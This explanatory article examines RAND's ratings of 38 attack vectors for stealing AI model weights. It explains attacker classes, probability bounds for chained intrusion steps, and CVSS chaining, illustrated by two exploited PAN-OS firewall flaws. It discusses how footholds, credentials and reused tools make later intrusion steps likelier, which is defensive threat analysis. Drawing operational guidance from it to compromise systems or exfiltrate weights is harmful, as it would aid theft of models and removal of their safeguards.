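# Why rating attack vectors one at a time can understate the risk of combined intrusions

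## What do feasibility ratings for attack vectors measure?

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, therefore plan against theft. They base part of that planning on estimates of how likely an attacker is to succeed with each known method, or attack vector, such as social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or exploiting software flaws. Separate estimates are easy to read and compare, but real intrusions tend to combine vectors, and the estimates don't show how success with one vector affects the chance of success with the next. Whether they make theft look more or less likely than it is depends first on what they measure.

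Model weights attract thieves because running a stolen model costs far less than training one. A training run turns computing power, data and research into one set of files. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Theft also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. Many safeguards are in the weights or close to them, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove these and distribute the unrestricted model at scale.

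Too few thefts of model weights are on record to calculate how often attempts succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, although RAND knew of at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its day. Feasibility ratings therefore rely on expert judgement, informed by break-ins at other kinds of target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report behind the cost figures above, collects such judgements in a table of 38 attack vectors, with separate ratings for five classes of attacker.

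### Five classes of attack, five levels of protection

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each one describes an operation's staff, length and budget, and what the attackers already have when they begin, rather than the organisation behind it.

| Class | Kind of operation | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
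| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have far fewer resources but hold real access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
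| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each class includes the capacities of all those below it. The classes classify operations rather than attackers, so one attacker can appear in several of them. A capable hacker group that attacks targets at random is running an OC2 operation. The top cyber-capable states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a few priorities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still includes the five classes among the models it reviews for profiling adversaries.

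The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts, and one at SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts. RAND worded SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 it considered that level out of reach. Companies have since adopted RAND's vocabulary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that calls its own levels "generally aligned" with RAND's, by which it means aligned with RAND's goals and principles, not with its specific measures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, other developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which are the threats in RAND's OC3 class. RAND used the ratings to help decide which protections belong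 at each level, so a mistake in the ratings can affect both the levels and the company policies that draw on them.

### Vectors, steps, routes and footholds

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover conventional digital attacks: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system (through a forgotten backup copy, for example). The other five cover attacks specific to AI systems, nontrivial access to data or networks, physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Nevo and colleagues included a vector if they had evidence of its successful use in the real world. Without such evidence, they included it if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said that cases exist but are not public.

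In one incident from RAND's appendix, attackers combined vectors to go after customer data held by the American retailer Target. They first got into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's access to Target's network to reach more sensitive areas. Each use of a vector within an intrusion is a *step*. A *foothold* is access that an attacker already holds and can start further steps from, such as the contractor's access in this case. A set of steps that together reach the intrusion's target is a *route*. A vector is a kind of method, so the same vector can be used for several steps on one route or on many different routes.

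An attack vector can be a complete route to the weights or one step in a longer attack. RAND notes that stolen credentials may give direct access to the weights or may only help an attacker reach tools for a more advanced attack. Side-channel attacks, which recover information from stray signals such as a machine's power use or radio emissions, can also play either role. Many experts think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because the files are so large and the channel is so slow, but a key that decrypts the weights is small enough to leak. The table has a single row for side-channel attacks, which covers both uses.

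### The scale

A feasibility rating is a number from 1 to 5 that stands for a range of probability. A 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, a 2 means 20–40%, a 3 means 40–60%, a 4 means 60–80%, and a 5 means more than 80%. Five rows from RAND's table show that an attacker's resources affect the feasibility of some vectors more than others.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
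| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting one's own agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks (those with no connection to the internet) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

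Amateurs could succeed at social engineering, and a professional gang almost certainly would. Placing an agent on the staff realistically takes a state. Across the table's 38 vectors, amateurs score 1 on 28 and never above 3, while OC5 operations score 5 on 20.

The bands are wide, which is a particular problem for the lowest one. RAND treats a rating of 1 as "likely infeasible", but the band runs from practically impossible up to a 20% chance, and few companies would ignore a risk near the top of that range. This matters for the vectors that RAND singles out as beyond the reach of OC1 to OC3 but open to states. (RAND counts eight of them in the text but lists nine in the table.) A company that worries only about criminals might drop all of these from its plans, but the table doesn't show which have a chance near zero and which have a chance of 15%.

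Some ratings are more reliable than others. They are rough, rounded averages of what experts told RAND in interviews and workshops. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and about the weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and more about OC4 and OC5 than about the other classes. The ratings that matter most for defence against states are therefore the ones the experts agreed on least.

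### What counts as success

RAND used a box of definitions to explain what the probabilities refer to, and gave the same definitions to the experts. Almost every clause in them changes how the table should be read.

The rating applies to a single operation. RAND points out that if many operations of the same class are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. The rating is also conditional on the operation being attempted, so it doesn't measure how often anyone will try.

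RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company with security at SL1, which means common protections such as multifactor authentication, access logs and commercial security software, and little else. If a vector exists to defeat a particular defence, however, RAND assumes the target has that defence. For example, an average company has no air-gapped network for its weights, but RAND rates the vector for reaching one as if it did. A frontier developer that has built up to SL3 is a harder target than the one the experts had in mind, and the table has no separate ratings for it.

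Success means that the attack contributes directly to the attacker's ability to steal weights, "even if the successful attack does not on its own provide full access". In RAND's example, an attacker who runs code on a random company device without useful permissions has not succeeded. If the same flaw brings the attacker closer to the weights, it counts, even if stealing them also requires other vectors. The 5 for social engineering by an OC3 operation therefore means a better than 80% chance that deceiving staff gets the attacker something useful. It is not an estimate of the chance that the operation steals the model.

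The likelihood itself has three ingredients, all of which must hold at once. The weakness must exist in the target. The attacker must be able to exploit it, which includes having the infrastructure and being able to carry out any other attacks that have to come first. And the attacker must be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, "when necessary to steal model weights". In symbols, with E for the weakness existing, A for ability and W for willingness, the rating is a band for

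P(E and A and W) = P(E) × P(A given E) × P(W given E and A).

Two attack vectors can have the same rating but respond differently when the risk of getting caught falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one weakness exists in 90% of targets and attackers can exploit it 90% of the time, but only 30% of those who can would dare to. The product is about 24%, a rating of 2. Another weakness exists in only 30% of targets, but 90% of attackers can exploit it and 90% of those would, which gives the same 24% and the same rating. If the risk of getting caught falls and willingness to exploit the first weakness rises to 90%, the chance of an attack through it jumps to 73%, a rating of 4. The chance for the second can barely rise, because willingness is already 90%.

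The clause about prior attacks is easy to miss. It matters for expanding illegitimate access, where OC3 gets a 5. An attacker must already have some access in order to expand it, so under RAND's definition the 5 must cover both getting in and going further. It is hard to know whether every expert rated it that way. An expert who pictured an attacker already on the network would have been answering a different question, and could easily have given the same number.

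The words "when necessary" also matter, because they make the rating a measure of what an attacker could do if it had to. OC5 gets a 5 for extortion, but a state that can get what it needs with a forged email will probably use that instead.

Finally, each rating describes the member of the class who is best at that attack. This matters most in OC3, which groups disgruntled employees with criminal syndicates. The class gets a 4 for finding and exploiting zero-days and a 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems. The syndicate may well account for the first rating and the employee for the second. The OC3 ratings taken together therefore describe a composite attacker who may not exist. RAND is not quite consistent here, since the note under the table refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the class. The box is more explicit than the note, and it is what the experts had in front of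 them.

### What the ratings leave out

The ratings are 2024 judgements of what was feasible then. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly, including social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. The low ratings for OC1 and OC2 are probably the most out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with people at offensive cyber operations and reaches the conclusion in its title. It adds that capabilities have outgrown the simpler test settings, so useful assessments now need live defenders who can detect and counter an attack. An amateur with a few days and $1,000 still fits the definition of OC1, but what that amateur can do with the money has changed since the experts made their ratings.

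RAND cautioned that its assessments might be too low and gave several reasons. Some vectors are unknown to the experts, and new ones will appear. The public sees only a fraction of advanced attacks, many of which run for years before anyone finds them, so evidence from detected cases makes such attacks look rarer and harder than they are. Estimates based on an attack's cost are also misleading, because a state that has already paid to develop a capability can use it again for far less than the full price. Finally, the analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and a company whose own government might turn against it is in a worse position.

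Those reasons would raise individual ratings. RAND also names two factors that individual ratings cannot capture, however accurate they are. The first is skill in the remaining parts of an attack, since the table covers only the actions that directly bring an attacker closer to the weights. The second is the ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together". RAND placed explicit analysis of both outside the scope of its chapter on vectors, but added that they influence the security levels indirectly, through the experts' assessments and recommendations. The levels therefore probably include some allowance for combined attacks, though the table doesn't show how large it is.

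A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the scheme from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It lists 44 vectors, most of them carried over from the earlier list. It makes the first report's point more bluntly, describing vectors as "individual techniques, not complete operations" and stating that a real campaign will typically chain several of them from different categories, in sequence or in parallel. The experts for this report also rated the vectors one at a time.

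## Why can the ratings not be multiplied or added into a chance of theft?

A security team can't work out how likely an attacker is to steal the weights by multiplying the ratings in RAND's table along a route or adding them up across routes. Either calculation depends on how success at one step affects the chance of success at another, which the table doesn't show. Even a correct assumption about dependence would not be enough, because success in the ratings means something less than theft, and the ratings don't all describe the same attacker.

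### All of the steps, or any of them

The two basic ways to combine attack steps are an AND, where the attacker needs every step, and an OR, where any one is enough. The intruders who went after Target's customer data had to break into the contractor and then use its access to Target's network, which is an AND. If a second supplier had also had access to that network, breaking into either one would have been enough, and that part of the intrusion would have been an OR. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses both in a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The attacker in the model can get in by phishing (sending deceptive messages) or by exploiting a software flaw, but then has to succeed at every later phase.

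RAND's table doesn't show how the vectors combine, and the report's text supports two readings. In their summary, Nevo and colleagues warn that vulnerability to just one vector can, in most cases, compromise an organisation's security, which suggests the vectors combine as an OR, where any one is enough. But their definition of success also includes steps that achieve nothing without several others.

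The arithmetic is simple if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one leaves the chances of the others unchanged. Write p1, p2 and so on up to pn for the chances of n steps. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give the standard formulas for two events, which extend to any number:

P(all succeed) = p1 × p2 × … × pn

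P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

The OR formula multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. Adding the chances of success is wrong even for independent vectors, because it counts an attacker who succeeds through two vectors twice. The sum is the average number of vectors that would succeed, which can be more than 1.

In the amateur column, 28 vectors score 1. If each had a 10% chance of success, the chances would add up to 280%, which is impossible. The OR formula gives about 95%, but that would mean an amateur with $1,000 almost always succeeds with at least one vector that RAND treats as likely infeasible. If the same few amateurs accounted for all the successes, the chance of at least one success would be only 10%, and the table gives no basis for choosing 95% over 10%.

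### Limits that hold under any dependence

An analyst who knows nothing about how the steps depend on one another can still say how high and how low the combined chance could be. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved the limits in 1935, and George Boole had known at least the AND limits in 1854:

max(0, p1 + p2 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest p

the largest p ≤ P(at least one succeeds) ≤ min(1, p1 + p2 + … + pn)

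Suppose 100 operations each try three steps, and 70 succeed at A, 90 at B and 50 at C. With these rates, anywhere from 10 to 50 operations could succeed at all three steps. The number is 50 if every operation that succeeds at C also succeeds at A and B. It is 10 if no operation fails twice, because then 30 fail at A, another 10 at B and another 50 at C (70 + 90 + 50 − 200 = 10). At least 90 operations succeed at one or more steps, since 90 succeed at B, and all 100 do if no operation fails twice.

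These limits are the tightest possible when only the separate probabilities are known. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) extends them to cases between AND and OR, where at least k of n events must happen. Suppose a company releases its weights only if two of three named employees approve, and an attacker has a 30% chance of deceiving each one. If the deceptions are independent, the attacker gets at least two approvals about 22% of the time. With no assumption about dependence, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 45%. The upper limit is higher than the 30% for a single employee because the attacker might always deceive either exactly two employees or none, so that no successful deception is wasted.

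### A route from the OC3 column

An OC3 operation might use three vectors on one route: finding and exploiting individual zero-days (rated 4, or 60–80%), expanding illegitimate access (rated 5, or 80–100%) and reaching additional, less secure copies of sensitive data (rated 3, or 40–60%). The midpoints of these bands are 70%, 90% and 50%, the same as in the count of 100 operations.

| Assumptions | Attacker needs all three | Any one is enough |
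|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, midpoints | 31.5% | 98.5% |
| Independent steps, full bands | 19–48% | 95–100% |
| Any dependence, midpoints | 10–50% | 90–100% |
| Any dependence, full bands | 0–60% | 80–100% |

If the attacker needs all three and they are independent, the chance of theft is between 19% (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4) and 48% (0.8 × 1 × 0.6). Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The lower limit is zero because the bottom ends of the bands add up to 1.8, which is less than 2. The upper limit is the top of the lowest band.

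The chance of theft could be anywhere from 0 to 60% for two reasons. First, each rating covers a band of probabilities, so the chance ranges from 19% to 48% even when the steps are independent. Second, the dependence between the steps is unknown. Even if every expert agreed on exact probabilities of 70%, 90% and 50%, the chance of theft could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, so better ratings alone would not settle it.

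Knowing only the direction of the dependence narrows the possible range. Ferson and colleagues show that when events can only be positively dependent, meaning that success at one never makes success at another less likely, assuming independence gives the lowest possible chance that all of them succeed (AND) and the highest possible chance that at least one does (OR). With the midpoints, the chance that all three steps succeed is between 31.5% and 50%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is between 90% and 98.5%. Multiplying therefore understates the risk from a route whose steps help one another, while the OR formula overstates the chance that at least one of several related attempts works.

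The lower limit becomes less useful as routes get longer. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that it is zero whenever the average probability is at most 1 − 1/n, which is 67% for three steps, 75% for four and 80% for five. Five steps that all have RAND's top rating could therefore have a combined chance anywhere from practically zero to 100%. If the steps were independent, the range would narrow to 33–100%, which is still wide because each multiplication compounds the width of the bands. Five independent steps rated 3 would have a combined chance of between 1% and 8%.

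Engineers meet the same problem when they estimate how often machines fail. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) works through a fault tree for a pressure tank, a diagram in which ANDs and ORs link the failures of parts to the failure of the whole system. The failure probability of each part was known only as a range. If the parts failed independently, the system's failure probability was between 3 and 4 in 100,000, but with no assumption about dependence the range widened to between 2.5 and 19 in 100,000. The paper also calculates how likely the tank was to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, using a more detailed description of the uncertainty about some parts. That likelihood was at least 97% if failures were independent, but could be anywhere from 0 to 100% with no assumption about dependence.

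Evidence about which steps succeed together narrows such ranges. Bhardwaj and colleagues study the reliability of teams of AI agents, which also depends on every stage succeeding. In one set of four-stage data, they used the success rates of each stage and each pair of stages to show that the whole process succeeded at least about 25% of the time. Adding the rates for groups of three stages raised that minimum to 41% and narrowed the range of possible answers by 86%. They had 717 recorded runs. No comparable record exists for theft of model weights, and RAND did not ask its experts about pairs.

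### What each rating already includes

Even if an analyst knew how the three steps depend on one another, the combined figure would be too high as an estimate of theft by that route. It would be the chance of three useful gains, which may fall well short of theft. The less secure copy of sensitive data might hold a password rather than the weights, or the zero-day might give access to one network while the copy is on another. A rating covers any result that helps the attacker, but the route requires particular results in particular places, which can only be less likely. The attacker must also get the weights out, and RAND notes that their size, which reaches terabytes, makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

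RAND's ratings cover any attacks that have to come first, so the rating for a later step already accounts for the chance of failing at an earlier one. Multiplying the two ratings counts that chance twice, which makes the estimated chance of theft too low.

The effect is largest when the ratings are low. Amateurs get a 3 for social engineering and a 2 for expanding illegitimate access, with midpoints of 50% and 30%. Under RAND's definition, the 30% is the chance of getting in and then expanding the access. If social engineering is the amateur's only way in, the chance of doing both is therefore 30%, but multiplying the midpoints gives 15%. If the experts instead pictured an attacker who was already inside, the 30% applies only after entry, and 15% is correct.

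The combined chance in the OC3 example also changes if an attacker can reach the less secure copies only by using a zero-day and then expanding its access. The rating of 3 for the copies then already covers the whole route, so the combined chance is 40–60% instead of 19–48%. This is the upper Fréchet limit, because a step that cannot happen without the others overlaps with them completely.

Multiplication itself is sound if it uses the right numbers. Anterola and colleagues define the probability of each phase as conditional on the success of all earlier phases, which gives the chain rule of probability:

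P(all succeed) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

The rule holds under any dependence, but it needs conditional likelihoods, and RAND's ratings are overall likelihoods. Having the right formula doesn't provide the missing values. For example, Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages and uses the same phase probabilities for every class of attacker.

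### One column, several attackers

Each rating describes whoever in the class is best at that attack, so multiplying two ratings from one column can combine the skills of different attackers. RAND grouped criminal syndicates and insiders in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. That grouping is sensible for planning a budget, but the two may have different skills.

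Suppose a syndicate is good at finding zero-days and expanding its access but seldom learns where the spare copies are. An employee knows where to look but has little technical skill. The numbers are invented, and the final column assumes that the steps are independent.

| Attacker | Zero-day | Expanding access | Less secure copies | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syndicate | 70% | 90% | 20% | 12.6% |
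| Insider | 5% | 30% | 50% | 0.75% |
| Best score for each vector | 70% | 90% | 50% | 31.5% |

The bottom row matches RAND's ratings of 4, 5 and 3, but its chance of theft is two and a half times too high for the syndicate and 42 times too high for the insider. The syndicate would have all three abilities if it bribed the insider, but the bribe is a separate step, which RAND rates 4 for OC3. If the bribe has a 70% chance of success, the midpoint of that band, and the steps are still assumed to be independent, the chance of theft falls from 31.5% to 22%.

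If the ratings are instead averages over the whole class, as the note under RAND's table implies, their product could be too high or too low, depending on whether attackers who are good at one vector are also good at the others.

The experts also assumed different targets for different rows, so multiplying the rating for social engineering by the one for reaching an air-gapped network gives a figure for an attack on a company that they did not consider as a whole.

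Even the set of experts differs from row to row, since most of them commented on only a minority of the vectors. Averaging their opinions hides a further kind of dependence. Suppose one expert thinks a state would succeed at each of two independent steps 90% of the time, and another thinks 10%. Each step averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the first expert's combined estimate is 81% and the second's is 1%, which average 41%. An expert who thinks states are strong will probably think so in every row, and multiplying the averages ignores this. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues distinguish this dependence, between uncertainties about the probabilities, from dependence between the events themselves. They found that analysts generally assume the uncertainties are independent, although dependence between them can change the result just as much.

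### What the table would have to contain

A combined estimate needs the order of the steps, because the order shows which steps are prerequisites and so which ratings already include others. Attack diagrams often omit this order too. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into smaller goals joined by ANDs and ORs, and an AND usually records only that the attacker needs every part. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) argues that an AND does not always imply a sequence and that sequences should be marked explicitly.

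The estimate also needs conditional likelihoods, including the chance that a step succeeds after others have failed, since an attacker who fails at one step may try another. Fully describing three steps takes seven probabilities instead of three, and describing n steps takes 2ⁿ − 1. All 38 vectors would need about 275 billion, more than any expert panel could estimate, so analysts have to choose particular routes and decide which dependences matter.

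The table doesn't list routes, so readers can't tell which ones share steps. Two routes that start from the same foothold both fail if the attacker never gains it, so their chances of success are not independent. The table also leaves out common causes, such as a skilled attacker or a careless target, that make many steps more likely to succeed.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, had to supply much of this information themselves to estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They chose nine scenarios, such as ransomware attacks by an OC3 operation, and broke each attack into steps. They connected their estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which others. Nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates for only one scenario, and for the rest the researchers used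 language models playing the part of experts. They still advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

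## How does one successful step make the next one cheaper or likelier?

An attacker who completes one step may gain the access that another step requires, information that helps with it, credentials or trust that get past a defence, or tools and knowledge to use again. Each of these makes the later step likelier to succeed or cheaper to try. A separate likelihood for the later step hides the change, because it averages over operations in which the earlier step succeeded and operations in which it failed:

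P(2) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) + P(not 1) × P(2 given not 1)

When the first step's success makes the second more likely, multiplying their separate probabilities understates the chance that both succeed. The shortfall is P(1) × [P(2 given 1) − P(2)], where P(2 given 1) is the probability that the second step succeeds once the first has.

The numbers below are invented. In every row, the earlier step has a 50% chance of success and the later step has an 80% chance if the earlier one succeeds, so the true chance that both succeed is 40%.

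| What the earlier step supplies | Later step | Chance without it | Chance on its own | Gap | Estimate for both from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A precondition | Using a flaw that only administrators can exploit | 0% | 40% | 40 points | 20% |
| Credentials | Logging in to a server | 10% | 45% | 35 points | 22.5% |
| Tools | Breaking into a second system of the same kind | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 27.5% |
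| Information | Deceiving an engineer | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 30% |

The estimate is least accurate when the later step has almost no chance of succeeding without the earlier one. The table also assumes that experts give overall likelihoods, as RAND's definition requires. An expert who imagined an attacker who had not completed any earlier step would give the figures in the third column, and multiplying those would put the estimate even further below 40%.

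### Access, information, trust and tools

A flaw that requires administrator access matters little to an outsider until another flaw grants that access. Suppose one operation in ten gains administrator access, and 70% of those use the flaw. Rated on its own, the flaw has a likelihood of 7%, a 1 on RAND's scale. Once an attacker has administrator access, the likelihood is 70%, a 4. The gap is wider when the earlier step is rarer, so some of the vectors that look safest in a table can have the largest increases in likelihood during an intrusion.

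Information usually has a smaller effect on any one step, because the step might have worked anyway. An attacker who has read a company's staff directory and its rules for approving access can send an engineer a more convincing request, but a cruder request sometimes works too. Information can also save effort without making a break-in any easier. Suppose one of five servers holds a copy of the weights, and an attacker has time to try only one server, with a 50% chance of breaking in. The chance of reaching the copy is 10% if the attacker picks a server at random, and 50% if the attacker knows which one holds it.

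Credentials and trust let an attacker use access that the defenders set up for someone else, as the intruders at Target did with the contractor's connection. In an example from Wang, Islam and colleagues' *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, an attacker has an 80% chance of getting a server to trust the attacker's machine. The attacker can then try to run commands on the server without a password, which succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of running those commands is therefore 72% at the outset and 90% once the server trusts the machine. Genuine credentials may also make attackers more willing to proceed, since their activity looks more like ordinary work.

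Attackers can reuse tools and knowledge across steps and across operations. RAND warned that a state can reuse a capability at a marginal cost far below what it paid for development. An analyst who charges the full cost to every step will therefore underestimate the attacker's willingness to try the later ones. Even a tool built for a failed attack may work in the next one. Attackers make a similar saving when they start several routes from one foothold.

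### How security teams score software flaws

RAND's table doesn't show how large these gaps are. The best-documented parallel is with software flaws, which analysts also score one at a time and attackers also combine.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Analysts record how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, based on how close the attacker must be, what privileges they need and whether a user has to do something. They also record how badly it could affect the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. These base metrics determine the base score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the non-profit that owns the standard, warns that a base score measures severity and that analysts should not use it alone to assess risk. Companies can adjust the score for current threats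 and their own systems, but public databases typically supply only the base score.

The scores are also rankings more than measurements. For version 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and ranked them with the method used to rank chess players. Experts consider a flaw with a score of 8 worse than one with a score of 4, but that doesn't make it twice as likely to let an attacker in.

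FIRST advises analysts scoring a single flaw to leave out later steps unless they are confident that the attacker can take them. In one example, a web server reveals its administrator password to any remote attacker who sends it a simple request. The analyst counts only a loss of confidentiality, because the attacker may have nowhere to type the password. In another example, someone already logged in to a machine obtains its administrator password. The analyst counts serious damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, because that person can log out and return as the administrator. The password's value depends on whether the attacker can take the next step, which the analyst doesn't know in the web server example.

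The guide has separate, optional advice for attacks that use several flaws, which it calls vulnerability chaining. Chaining is not a formal metric, but an analyst may give a chain its own score by combining the least restrictive exploitability metrics with the most serious impact metrics, and should list the separate scores beside it. FIRST gives the example of one flaw that does serious damage but requires an account on the machine, and another that lets a remote attacker run code there, with only minor effects, if a user takes some small action. An attacker who exploits the remote flaw gains the local access needed to exploit the damaging one. The chain therefore lets a remote attacker do serious damage, which neither flaw allows alone.

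This rule accounts for preconditions but doesn't estimate the chance of success. If the damaging flaw were very complex to exploit, the chain would still get the remote flaw's lower complexity rating. That may be reasonable for describing a worst case, but it would overstate the likelihood of success, because the attacker still has to succeed at the harder step.

### Two firewall flaws in November 2024

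In November 2024, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PAN-OS, the software on Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. The first, CVE-2024-0012, is an authentication bypass. According to Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS*, it lets anyone who can reach a firewall's management web page become an administrator without logging in. The company rates it 9.3, or critical. The second, CVE-2024-9474, is a privilege escalation that lets an administrator act with root privileges, the highest on the device. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-9474 PAN-OS* rates it 6.9, or medium, partly because the attacker must already be an administrator.

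The bypass removes that obstacle. For a rough comparison, the web server's flaw in FIRST's leaked-password example is open to any remote attacker, has one serious impact and scores 8.8. The privilege escalation would have much the same profile if it required no privileges, so for an attacker who has already used the bypass, its score would be closer to 9 than to 7.

Under FIRST's chaining rule, the bypass and the medium-severity privilege escalation together score 9.3, the same as the bypass alone, because the bypass already has the least restrictive exploitability metrics and its impacts are at least as serious as those of the escalation. The escalation therefore adds nothing to the score, although it takes the attacker from administrator to root. Security teams that look only at the higher score will see how urgent the bypass is, but not why the escalation matters.

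A company that fixed only flaws with scores of 7 or more would have left the escalation flaw in place. Fixing the bypass would have broken this chain, but an attacker with a stolen administrator password could still have used the escalation. Palo Alto Networks gave the escalation flaw its highest urgency rating despite the medium score.

The company also published a lower score of 5.9 for both flaws on firewalls that accept management connections only from trusted internal addresses. An attacker would then need privileged access through one of those addresses before using either flaw. The bypass otherwise has no precondition, so adding one explains some of its drop from 9.3, though the company also counted fewer impacts in the restricted case.

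CISA (2024), the American government's cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 18 November because of evidence of active exploitation, despite the escalation flaw's medium score. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, reported a notable increase in attacks after outside researchers began publishing technical details on 19 November. It concluded with high confidence that a working exploit combining the two flaws was publicly available. That one exploit made both steps easier for all attackers, because they no longer had to work out how to use either flaw.

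### Why averages and maximums mislead

Companies often want a single score for a whole network, and the obvious shortcuts are to average the scores of its flaws or take the highest. *Aggregating CVSS Base Scores for Semantics-Rich Network Security Metrics*, a 2012 paper by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, shows what goes wrong with these shortcuts. In its example, two computers sit behind firewalls, and an attacker on the internet must take over the front one to reach the back one. One is a server whose remote-login service has a flaw scored 7.6. The other is a workstation whose device-discovery service has a flaw scored 6.8, which attackers can exploit only from the same local network.

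The average is 7.2 and the maximum is 7.6, whichever computer is in front. But if the server is the only valuable machine, its position matters a great deal, because an attacker can attack it directly when it is in front but must first take over the workstation when the server is behind it.

Multiplying also gives the same answer for both orders. Wang and colleagues divide each score by 10 and use the result as the probability that an attacker exploits the flaw once its preconditions are met. They otherwise assume that the exploits are independent, so the chance of exploiting both flaws is 0.76 × 0.68, or 0.52. This method accounts for one exploit making another possible, but not for it making the other easier. When the server is in front, taking it over puts the attacker on the local network that the workstation's flaw requires.

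Cheng and colleagues account for an earlier step by adjusting the metric it changes. They use an older version of CVSS, in which exploitability is 20 × distance × complexity × authentication. The workstation's flaw has a distance value of 0.646, which means the attacker must be on an adjacent network. Once the attacker has compromised the server, Cheng and colleagues replace that value with 1, the value for flaws that attackers can exploit from anywhere. Exploitability rises from 3.18 to 4.93, the score rises from 6.8 to 7.6, and the chance of exploiting both flaws becomes 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.58.

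| Method | Server in front | Workstation in front |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Highest score | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Multiplying unadjusted scores | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Conditional probability chosen by the analyst | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Adjusting the distance metric | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The fourth row comes from an earlier method by Frigault and colleagues, which uses a Bayesian network. It allows for the dependence, but the analyst has to choose the conditional probability (0.8 here) without a rule. Adjusting the metric instead ties the change to something specific the attacker has gained.

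The small increase from 0.52 to 0.58 probably understates the effect. Exploitability went up by 55%, but the score went up by only 12%, because most of the score comes from impact, which stayed the same. Under this formula, a flaw with the most serious impacts would still score 5.3 if it were practically impossible to exploit, and dividing by 10 would turn that into a 53% chance. The figure for the workstation in front is doubtful for a similar reason. Its flaw can be exploited only from the local network, so the chance for an attacker on the internet should be near zero unless another step comes first, but the formula only lowers the score for that requirement.

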